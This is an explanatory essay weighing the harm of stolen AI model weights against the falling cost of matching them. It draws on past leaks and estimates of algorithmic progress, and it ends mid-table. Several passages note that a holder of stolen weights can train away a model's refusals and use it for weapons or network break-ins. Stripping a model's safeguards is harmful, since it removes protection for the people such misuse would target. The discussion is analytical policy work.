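# Stolen AI models and the falling cost of matching them: which does more to spread a capability?

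## What is a leaked model, and why do two trends pull its importance in different directions?

A leaked AI model is one whose weights have left its developer's control without the developer's consent. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for most purposes anyone who has them has the model. A thief can copy in an afternoon what took the developer a great deal of money and work to build. It is less clear how worrying this is, because better models keep arriving and a stolen copy soon falls behind. Building an equally good model also gets cheaper every year, so other people will soon build, or download for free, models that can do much of what the stolen one can.

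### Weights, and what they cost to make and to use

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

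Training a model produces a file of weights. The policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a model with a trillion weights would take up a few terabytes. A file that size fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it costs next to nothing and leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice. The research organisation RAND (2024) identified the weights as the thing most worth guarding because they combine the computation, the training data and the accumulated improvements in method that went into the model. Rebuilding the weights requires all of that, while someone with a copy needs only chips to run it on and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

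The developer pays for training once. Running the model, called inference, costs very little each time someone uses it. RAND's figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, are old but still show the difference in scale. Training cost about $78 million, while producing a thousand tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes, cost less than half a cent. The money spent on training could have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

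That gap is why *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen one "at negligible marginal cost". Copying a model does cost almost nothing, but the phrase slightly understates the cost of running it. Newer models often work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they answer better with more computation, so a thief with few chips gets less out of the same file.

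### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

Most people who use a leading model don't have its weights. They send requests to the developer, whose machines run the model and return the answers. A closed model is one that developers offer only in this way. The developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, and shut down accounts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, but the weights stay on the developer's machines.

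Someone who holds the weights can run the model unmonitored on private machines. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, but a holder can remove those refusals with further training. The holder can also pass the file on, and the developer can't recall it or force a correction onto it. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker can probe the model for flaws that similar closed models share, which is harder to do through a service that monitors its users.

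Someone who holds a leaked model still lacks the search, tools and other software that the commercial product usually includes, along with the developer's later improvements to the product.

Weights can leak in several ways, including theft, in which an outsider breaks in or an insider takes a copy. Thieves have many opportunities because a developer that serves a model to the public keeps the same unchanged weights on machines across many data centres, some of them rented, as *CloakLM* points out. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In a more recent borderline case, Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, disclosed that a breach of some customer accounts had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in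 Weeks* (2026). Unfinished models from customers' accounts are less valuable to a thief than a finished model from a leading laboratory.

In unauthorised sharing, a developer gives the weights to a researcher or business partner, and someone on the receiving end posts them online. By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked this way and could not be recalled, and RAND thought a second arguably counted too. It cited models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks came from people to whom the developer had given access, so they don't contradict the finding that nobody had documented a theft.

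Developers also publish weights on purpose. An open-weight model is one anyone may download, and Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released some. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, since the training code and data usually stay private.) Once the weights are out, it makes little technical difference whether the developer meant to release them. But a developer planning a release can test the model first, or strip dangerous material from its training data, whereas a thief takes the model as it is. A published model is also available to everyone at once, while a government that steals one may well keep it to itself.

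### How ability is scored

Judging whether a stolen model has fallen behind, or whether a cheaper one has caught up with it, requires a measure of ability. The usual measure is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. The research group Epoch AI estimates that within one to three years, the best models get close to full marks on a benchmark, and it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

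Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 by its own account, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works out each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, at 166.

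An index of general ability can mislead in the cases that matter for leaks. A highly specialised model may score low and still be very good at its one job. Developers can also tune their models to popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, so the real gap between open and closed models may be larger than the gap in their scores. Even the ranking of the top models depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra, first overall and first in mathematics, scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. For someone who wants to do a particular thing with a model, the useful measure is a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability, such as doing one task reliably, that is held constant over time.

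### Two trends

A stolen copy of a model keeps the abilities the model had on the day it was taken, unless its holder improves it. If someone had stolen GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, the copy would have matched the frontier, the highest level that any model had reached. Thirteen months later, it would have been 16 ECI points below the frontier. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first, most expensive stage, and from extra computation when the model is used. A skilled holder could add some of both to a stolen model, though a small criminal group could probably do less of this than a state with its own AI laboratories.

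Meanwhile, the reproduction cost, which is the cost at a given date of training a new model that reaches a fixed capability, is falling. Chips do more calculations per dollar than they used to. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data, also lets models reach the same capabilities with less computation, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. A developer can sometimes lower the cost further by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. And most people who want a capability will never pay the reproduction cost, because someone else will pay it and give the model away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking ability that October.

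Newer models make a stolen model outdated, and falling costs let more people build one as good, but these trends together are not a reason to dismiss the danger. The first makes the theft less important only for uses where an outdated model is worth little. Some abilities are dangerous however old the model is, which is why people worry about outdated abilities becoming cheap to reproduce. For those abilities, only the second trend makes the theft less important, and it does so by spreading the same danger to more people.

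### Relative and absolute value

A ladder that reaches a second-floor window has two kinds of value. Its relative value comes from being better than what others have. In a contest to pick the highest apples on a tree, it wins until a neighbour turns up with a longer one. Its absolute value depends on what it can do, whatever anyone else owns, so it is just as useful to a burglar after the neighbour buys the longer ladder.

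A model that writes the best code has mostly relative value to a company selling programming help, because customers can leave once a rival offers a better one. A stolen copy of last year's leader would therefore make a poor business. A model that can break into a certain kind of network has absolute value to anyone who wants to get into that network, even if better models exist. For example, developers of the Firefox web browser publish security fixes some time before users receive them. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, even though it was months behind the frontier in hacking ability when Epoch published the finding.

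Absolute value is not permanent, though, because defenses improve. Firefox users, for example, eventually get their update. Where defenders have better models than attackers, they may find and close the holes first, so an attacker's success also depends partly on relative ability. Most real uses have a mix of absolute and relative value.

The distinction helps with a disagreement about whether weights are worth stealing or guarding. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that other governments would pay much for stolen weights if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. That holds for a buyer content with a slightly older model. But the same list of motives includes removing a model's safeguards to use it for bioterrorism or weapons development, and what matters then is whether the free models can do the job yet. Brundage grants that not every system needs strict protection,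 but argues that some weights will always be worth protecting well, such as those that cost billions of dollars or perform very sensitive tasks. The two positions are compatible, because an average leading model may be barely worth stealing while an exceptional one is worth a great deal.

### Time gained

If a capability is going to spread anyway, the harm from a leak lies in its spreading sooner. Call this the time gained: how much earlier an actor has a capability because of the leak than it would have had it otherwise. It is a relative of what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, but it counts in months. For an actor that cannot get the capability through a developer's service, because safeguards block the use, it comes to

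time gained = (the earlier of *build date* and *free date*) − *leak date*

where the build date is when the actor could first have a model of its own with that capability, the free date is when an open-weight model first has it, and the leak date is when a usable leaked copy reaches this particular actor. If the right-hand side is negative, the leak came too late to matter and the time gained is zero.

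Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost halves every year. A group with $1 million to spend would have to wait between six and seven years to build it, so a leak today would give the group the capability that much sooner. Now suppose that somebody will publish an equally able model in six months. The leak then gains the group only six months, and the falling cost matters only if it helps the publisher build the model. A large company with $100 million to spend gains even less from the leak, roughly the months it would have needed to train the model.

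Small gains can still add up. Stealing one model may give an actor a capability six months early, and an actor that steals every new model stays six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about releases, arguing that a series of individually acceptable increases in risk can compound into a large one.

The formula also has no single answer for all leaks, because the build date depends on the actor's budget and the free date depends on the capability. We can only ask how much earlier a leak gives a particular actor a particular capability than falling costs or a free release would.

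## How does a stolen model lose value, and what happened to models that leaked?

A stolen model keeps its abilities. It loses value only because newer models outperform it, an equally good model becomes free to download, newer models of the same ability cost less to run, and its holder doesn't get the developer's updates and supporting software. How much each of these matters depends on what the holder wants. All of them hurt a thief who sells access to the model, but they may barely affect a criminal who needs it for one job.

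### Newer models outperform it

A stolen model loses the most value when its holder's customers or opponents can use newer models. A reseller's customers leave when the developer offers something better. A rival company that secretly builds its product on stolen weights has the same trouble, and would have to steal again to keep up. For a state, the loss depends on the task. An intelligence agency can still translate intercepted messages as well as before, but the copy is less useful for breaking into networks if the defenders have a better model. Criminals face the same problem, but they can often pick victims who have not kept up.

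Epoch AI found that the highest score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the release in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

A stolen copy therefore falls behind the frontier faster in some years than in others. GPT-4 scores 126 on the index. A year after its release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored less than half a point higher, so a copy of GPT-4 stolen on release day would have stayed roughly level with the frontier for a year. A copy of GPT-5 stolen on its release day would have been 6 points behind after six months.

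Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a new record, scoring 174 on its release on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. (Epoch's September figure for Astra was 166. Scores shift as new results come in, and Epoch had also changed its statistical method, which moved the stronger models by about one point on average.) Extending Epoch's trend line for models released up to June gives a frontier score of about 168 by that date. Fable's score could be the start of faster progress, perhaps because AI now does some of the research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

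Suppose someone stole Fable 5.2 in early December 2026, and assume its score of 174 was the frontier that day. If the frontier then rises 14 points a year, the copy will be 7 points behind after six months. But if Fable 5.2 was an unusually large jump, progress may slow until the older trend line catches up, and the copy would stay near the frontier for longer.

| Time since theft | Frontier, climbing from 174 | Copy is behind by | Frontier, back on the older trend line | Copy is behind by |
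|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 181 | 7 points | 176 | 2 points |
| 12 months | 188 | 14 points | 183 | 9 points |

A two-point gap would be hard to detect, since Epoch's margin of error for a single leading model usually spans five or six points. A 14-point gap is large, because the best non-reasoning models gained only about 11 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The example also favors the thief by assuming that they take the newest model and can use it at once. A model that is already four months old when the thief gets it running starts about five points behind.

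### An equal model becomes free, or cheaper to run

When a developer publishes an equally good model, the stolen copy still works as well as before, but it is no longer scarce. This is worst for a reseller, whose customers can now download a substitute or pay any hosting company to run it. A rival company loses whatever lead the stolen weights gave it. A state loses its exclusive possession, and has risked a diplomatic quarrel for something it could now get for free. Criminals lose very little and may even be better off, because they can download a free model instead of dealing with the thief.

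A stolen model also becomes expensive to run compared with its successors. It needs about as much computation per answer as it did on the day of the theft, while developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, and the two are less than a point apart on Epoch's index. If someone had stolen Fable 5 on the day it was released, their copy would have been relatively expensive to run within about six weeks.

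Running costs matter in proportion to how much the holder runs the model. A reseller answering millions of requests would soon lose money or customers, as would a company with a popular product. Running costs would also matter to a state that wants to read a whole population's messages, but not to a criminal who needs a few hundred answers. Even heavy users' costs fall somewhat over time, because cheaper chips lower the cost of running old models as well as new ones, and better software for running models can do the same.

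### Updates, fresh knowledge and supporting software

A model's training data stops at some date, which is May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. A stolen copy lacks information about later events, such as the discovery of a software flaw, unless the holder trains it further or connects it to a search tool. It also keeps any faults that the developer later corrects in its own version. These are nuisances for a company that needs a reliable product and for a reseller competing with one, but a state with its own AI laboratory can do the upkeep itself.

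A stolen model can be hard to run. In an online discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant said that an engineer could work out much of the design from the weights file, which lists the size of each block of numbers and often gives it a helpful name. Another thought that rebuilding the rest could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished inventions the model contained. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, took a fair amount of work to run properly even though engineers had a paper describing it and a working but faulty version of the code. The participants were making informed guesses, and they agreed that the problem may seldom arise, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach some of the code.

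Supporting software can also leak without the weights. Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Such code can't replace a model, but it would be useful to a thief who already had the weights.

Being cut off from the developer has one advantage for the thief, which is that a stolen copy keeps working when the developer suspends its service. Anthropic at one point suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and customers had to wait until it was restored.

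### Could a thief make money from it?

A thief who steals for profit is exposed to all these losses. In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that such a thief would earn little from selling either the weights or access to the model.

Banerjee argues that a thief selling access to a stolen model could be undercut by its developer. The thief hasn't paid for training, but the developer has already spent that money and can't get it back by losing customers, so in a price war it can cut its price to the cost of running the model. The developer can probably run the model more cheaply than the thief, since it has far more chips and spreads its costs over far more customers. Banerjee thinks Russia, for example, lacks the infrastructure to undercut OpenAI.

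Running the stolen model as a public service would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase. The developer could then test a suspicious new service just by typing in the phrase.

The price argument works well for customers who can buy from the developer. It is weaker for customers the developer turns away because of where they are or what they want to do. For them, the main alternative to the stolen model is the best open-weight model, and the thief can charge for the difference in quality as long as it lasts. Some companies seem willing to break rules to get a leading model's abilities. The OECD page also covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms extracted capabilities from Claude through large networks of accounts. If the accusation is right, though, sellers of stolen weights would also face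 weaker demand, since the most likely buyers have found another way to get part of what they want.

A thief selling the weights themselves would need only one rich buyer. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more and doubts that a state would pay it. Some arithmetic supports him. If an equal model will be free in four months, $100 million buys a head start at $25 million a month. Each week spent negotiating the sale and setting up the model shortens the head start and raises the price per month. The buyer also can't know whether the thief will sell the same file to somebody else, and the thief can't stop the buyer from reselling it. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would be interested, which leaves few customers. One of them might still pay if it believed that a few months could decide the race.

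Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models. He sees real value in stealing one that speeds up AI research, and he allows that a thief might profit from selling access to a model that nobody else offers. He expects the profit to be brief because the developer would release its best model and undercut the thief, although he adds in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down.

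That response makes sense if the developer was holding the model back for ordinary commercial reasons, but much less sense if it thinks the model is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected organisations, and in June it launched Fable 5, which it called "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". Anyone who had stolen the April model would have had about two months in which the public could buy nothing in its class from Anthropic. Anthropic could have shortened that time only by releasing the model before it judged the safeguards ready. Even after June, a thief's customers might still have wanted the stolen version, because they could have removed its safeguards.

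So Banerjee's argument holds for most models that are already on sale, though his exception is probably larger than he suggests. Two months is too short to build an ordinary business on, but it could be long enough to sell break-ins, or to sell the model to people who carry them out.

### What the known leaks can show

None of the three best-known leaks led to a resale business of the kind Banerjee describes. The leaked models were an image model from NovelAI in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in 2024, and people shared the files for all three online.

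Those cases became well known because the files were public. A government that stole a model and kept it to itself would leave no such public evidence, so the known cases probably leave out the thefts in which a copy keeps its value longest. None of the 2026 incidents mentioned so far is a confirmed theft of a finished frontier model.

None of the three leaked models matched the best model of its day for long, if at all, so they are better evidence of how quickly a good model loses its value than of what would happen if someone stole the best one.

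### NovelAI's image model, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service, owned by the US company Anlatan, that writes stories and draws anime pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach three days later. Source code leaked, and the image model's weights were soon circulating too. This looks more like outright theft than the other two leaks, and it fits poorly with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that they knew of no confirmed theft of weights. But Anlatan was a small company with a specialised product, while most discussions of theft are about leading general models.

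Much of what leaked was already free. NovelAI had built its model by taking Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, and training it further on anime pictures. Customers were paying for the results of that extra training, which the leak made available for free.

NovelAI had clearly surpassed the leaked model by 15 November 2023, thirteen months after the breach, when it released V3. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous guide, reports that V3 was based on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, drew larger pictures, and could imitate the styles of specific artists, whose names NovelAI had filtered out of the training labels for the leaked model. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes the later V4 as having a much larger dataset and accepting longer instructions. Subscribers who wanted the best pictures therefore had good reason to keep paying rather than use the leaked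 model.

NovelAI eventually released the weights of what it calls its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The file dates in NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* suggest that it did so in August 2024, almost two years after the leak. The official release restricts commercial use, so it did not make the stolen copies legal for every purpose, but hobbyists no longer needed them.

Meanwhile, the leaked weights had spread into other models. People who make image models often blend the weights of several existing ones, and the merged model carries traces of each. In a thread called *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked the maker of one merged model whether it contained NovelAI's. The maker replied that NovelAI's model was not the base but might have come in through a merge, and that he could no longer remember which models he had used. He planned to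 avoid leaked models in the next version but did not want to rebuild the current one, which would be expensive.

Anlatan tried to stop the copying by sending Google a copyright complaint on 12 November 2022 about an online notebook that distributed the leaked files. A user later reposted the complaint under the title *anything-v3.0 DMCA*. Such a complaint can remove a link to the original file, but it is much less useful against a blended model whose maker does not know what went into it.

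### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported, and presented this as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research. On 3 March, someone posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests within days, and the hosting site Hugging Face complied, but by then copies were spreading through file-sharing networks that no single company controlled.

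OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4, eleven days after LLaMA leaked. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, and the largest LLaMA scores 110. GPT-4's release made little difference to most people who had downloaded LLaMA, because they wanted a model they could run and alter themselves, and OpenAI did not offer GPT-4 on those terms. The leaked copy would lose its value to them when a model they could download for free matched it.

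Open-weight models took longer to match the largest version of LLaMA than the smallest. The smallest scores 96. Seven weeks after the leak, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had Falcon-7B, an open-weight model of similar size that scores 94, a tie given the margins of error. In Epoch's data, the first open-weight model to score higher than the largest LLaMA is Meta's own Llama 2, at 114, which the company released on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak. Meta also permitted many commercial uses of Llama 2, so companies could build on it openly, whereas using the leaked LLaMA in a product would have broken Meta's terms.

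The largest LLaMA then became wasteful to run. In late September 2023, less than seven months after the leak, Mistral released a model with 7 billion weights that scores 112. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion weights and scores 110. The margins of error overlap, so Mistral's model may not be better, but it is about as good at roughly a ninth of the size, and a smaller model needs less memory and computation for each answer.

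The tools people built for LLaMA have lasted much longer than the model. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers without specialised chips. It now runs many other models, including ones from Mistral, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and many popular programs for running models at home are built on it. Its developers were still releasing new versions in November 2026, more than three years after anyone had a good reason to prefer the original LLaMA.

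Researchers also built other models from LLaMA. A team at Stanford University trained its smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Alpaca behaved much like one of OpenAI's earlier commercial models and cost so little to make that other people could copy the method. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the time, noted that the Stanford team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. It also noted the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors would use the leaked copy.

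The leak was only partly responsible for this. Meta had published the code for running LLaMA, and approved researchers could have made Alpaca without any leaked file. Llama 2 would also have given hobbyists a better model to work with in July anyway. The leak probably gave them a few months' head start, and what they built in that time remained useful after the leaked model no longer was. Measuring only the model's ability would miss this.

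### Mistral's "Miqu", 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face without saying who had made it, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same instruction format as Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had made it by training Llama 2 further and finished the main part of that training in September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

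Someone had quantised the copy, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on weaker machines, which usually makes it less accurate. The copy also carried a watermark. Banerjee's secret phrase is a proposed way to identify a stolen model, but Mistral was already marking copies that it gave to customers.

Miqu did very well for an old, compressed model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported early tests in which it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most measures. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model at the time. For a few weeks, anyone could download something close to what Mistral was selling. However, these were quick tests by enthusiasts, and Miqu has no score in Epoch's published data.

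Within three months of the leak, Mistral and Meta had released three models that were probably better than Miqu, and two of them were free. Early tests suggest Miqu was about as good as the first Mixtral, which scores 118 on Epoch's index, or slightly better. Mistral Large, released on 26 February, 29 days after the leak, scores 121. In mid-April, Mistral published a larger Mixtral that also scores 121, and Meta published Llama 3, whose larger version scores 123.

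Mistral seems to have been relaxed about the leak. The Decoder found no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. Mensch commented on the page where the model was posted, joking that the uploader "might consider attribution". Mistral had less to lose from the leak because it was about to release a better model.

In March 2025, Mensch told Fortune (2025) that Mistral's revenue had grown 25-fold over the previous year, but he would not give the starting figure. A young company can grow that fast when it starts with very little revenue, and nobody knows what Mistral would have earned without the leak. Still, the free copy of an old model did not stop customers from paying for Mistral's newer models and the services around them.

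## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed capability fall?

Estimates of how fast the cost of matching an existing AI model falls range from about 2× to 60× a year. Some of that range reflects uncertainty, because researchers have little good data. The rest arises because people measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Catch-up progress is how fast the computation needed to train a model with an already achieved capability falls. Suppose the first model to pass a certain exam took 100 units of computation to train, and a year later another developer needs only 10 units to train a model that passes. Catch-up progress that year was 10×. This rate matters most for judging a leak because it determines when others could build a model as good as the stolen one.

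Improvement at the frontier is the rate at which the best score rises. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a yearly gain about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. We can't infer from that gain how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, because developers also spend more each year. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. A developer with five times the computation and methods three times as efficient can do what would have taken 15 times the computation a year earlier. The best score may rise a lot as a result, even though matching last year's best model still takes a third of the computation it did then. Scores can also rise when training computation falls. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5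 was clearly the better model.

The price of running a model at a fixed level of capability is what a user pays for answers of a given quality. Competition between hosting companies can lower this price even if training costs stay the same. The price matters to everyone who uses a model, including a thief, but it has little effect on who can build one.

Any of these costs can be written as a yearly factor or as a halving time. If a cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* months it is *r*^(−*t*/12) of what it was. Setting that equal to one half and solving for *t* gives

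halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *r*

| Yearly fall | Halving time | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

The cost of training also depends on the price of computation. Epoch estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, so if the computation needed falls tenfold in a year, the computing bill falls about thirteenfold. The estimates below cover only the computing for the final training run, and leave out what developers spend on staff, data and failed experiments.

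### Where the figure of 3× a year comes from

For years the usual figure was about 3× per year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 231 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. All the models were tested on predicting the next word in passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

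The analysis starts from a regularity that researchers had already found. A model's prediction error, *L*, falls in a predictable way as the number of weights, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*, increase:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants the researchers fit to the data. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's improvements have the same effect as a bigger model and more text, so they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially over time. Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of efficiency.

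In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The margin of error runs from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

This figure is now historical, since it stops in 2023. It also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason. Many of the recent gains have come from post-training.

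The formula also rests on the doubtful assumption that efficiency depends only on the date, as though every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author of both papers, discusses this kind of assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

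### Newer models and faster estimates

Studies that include more recent models mostly find faster progress. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues described a model's score, *C*, as

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training computation, *k* is how much the score rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* goes up, a developer can reach the same score with less computation, and log *F* falls by the increase in *b* divided by *k*. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differed in computation and little else, and they had only twelve, all from Meta's Llama families. Their main result was 6× a year, but the plausible range ran from 2× to 50× depending on which family they used.

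A different statistical fit to their data gave 20× a year. A third method, which didn't use the formula, tracked how the smallest amount of computation that reached a given score changed over time. It gave a middle value of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×, and the researchers put it in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. Ho's guide for Epoch AI also lists a lower estimate from 2025, by Whitfill and two colleagues, of 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 40×.

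Aaron Scher preferred the direct method and applied it to more models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he combined Epoch's estimates of training computation with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis publishes as an average of ten benchmarks.

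Scher set thresholds on the index at every five points. For each threshold, he picked the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that threshold.

The rate of decline depends on the score. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to reach 20 points, and the computation needed to reach that score then fell 8.6× a year until July 2025. The computation needed for 40 points fell 16.5× a year, although Scher had less than eight months of data. The fitted line for 45 points implies a fall of 30,000× a year, which is not a realistic estimate.

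Scher combined the slopes into a single figure by weighting each threshold according to his judgment and averaging on a logarithmic scale. The result was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. The median across thresholds was 16×, which is a better summary because a single implausibly steep slope has little effect on it. Using only the computation estimates that Epoch marks as confident lowers the weighted average to 47× and the median to 13×. After taking other studies into account, Scher forecast a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate would lie between 2× and 200×.

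He also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. He calculated that training Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, while training the newer and smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23. The newer model scored higher with an eleventh of the computation, which is equivalent to a fall of more than 45× a year.

### Does 60× hold up?

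Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, challenged Scher in an online exchange, saying he thought two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a capability level used more computation than it needed, the next one to reach it looks like a bigger advance than it is.

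When Scher removed both models and reran the analysis, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about how much the two models mattered, although he still thought the drop in the average was large for two data points.

Still, these estimates can exaggerate the rate of progress when the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of computation. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached 45, apparently with far less computation. That difference did not come from a vastly better method invented that week. Missing data makes the problem worse. OpenAI's o1 had reached Grok 3's level earlier, but Scher had no good estimate of the computation used to build it. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month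 after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If computation kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Shah suggested treating catching up with Grok or Llama separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That separation would be useful for judging leaks, because other developers can soon match a wasteful model with much less computation. Stealing such a model therefore gives the thief a shorter lead than one would expect from its training cost. Matching an efficient model with much less computation takes longer.

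Shah also pointed out that later models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and that test questions end up in training data over time. Both make a newer, cheaper model look more capable than it is. Scher agreed that these were important limitations.

They disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher saw the invention of reasoning training as progress like any other, and asked why anyone would leave it out. Shah replied that catch-up figures are supposed to track the cost of getting a result, and a reasoning model moves part of that cost from training to use. In Scher's own pair of Qwen models, the newer one took one-eleventh as much computation to train but wrote about seven times as many tokens when answering the questions in the index. Scher estimated that answering them all cost about $3.40 with the older model and $38 with the newer one.

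Scher doesn't think running costs matter much for dangerous uses, because they are small. He cites a study in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success. His argument holds for a criminal who needs only a few successes, but Shah expects running costs to matter more for harder tasks that models are only beginning to manage.

By the end their views were fairly close. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and each of them forecast how little training computation a model would need to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Their reference point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9. Epoch estimated its training computation at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

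| | Least computation | Implied fall in a year | 80% range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20× | 2× to 200× |
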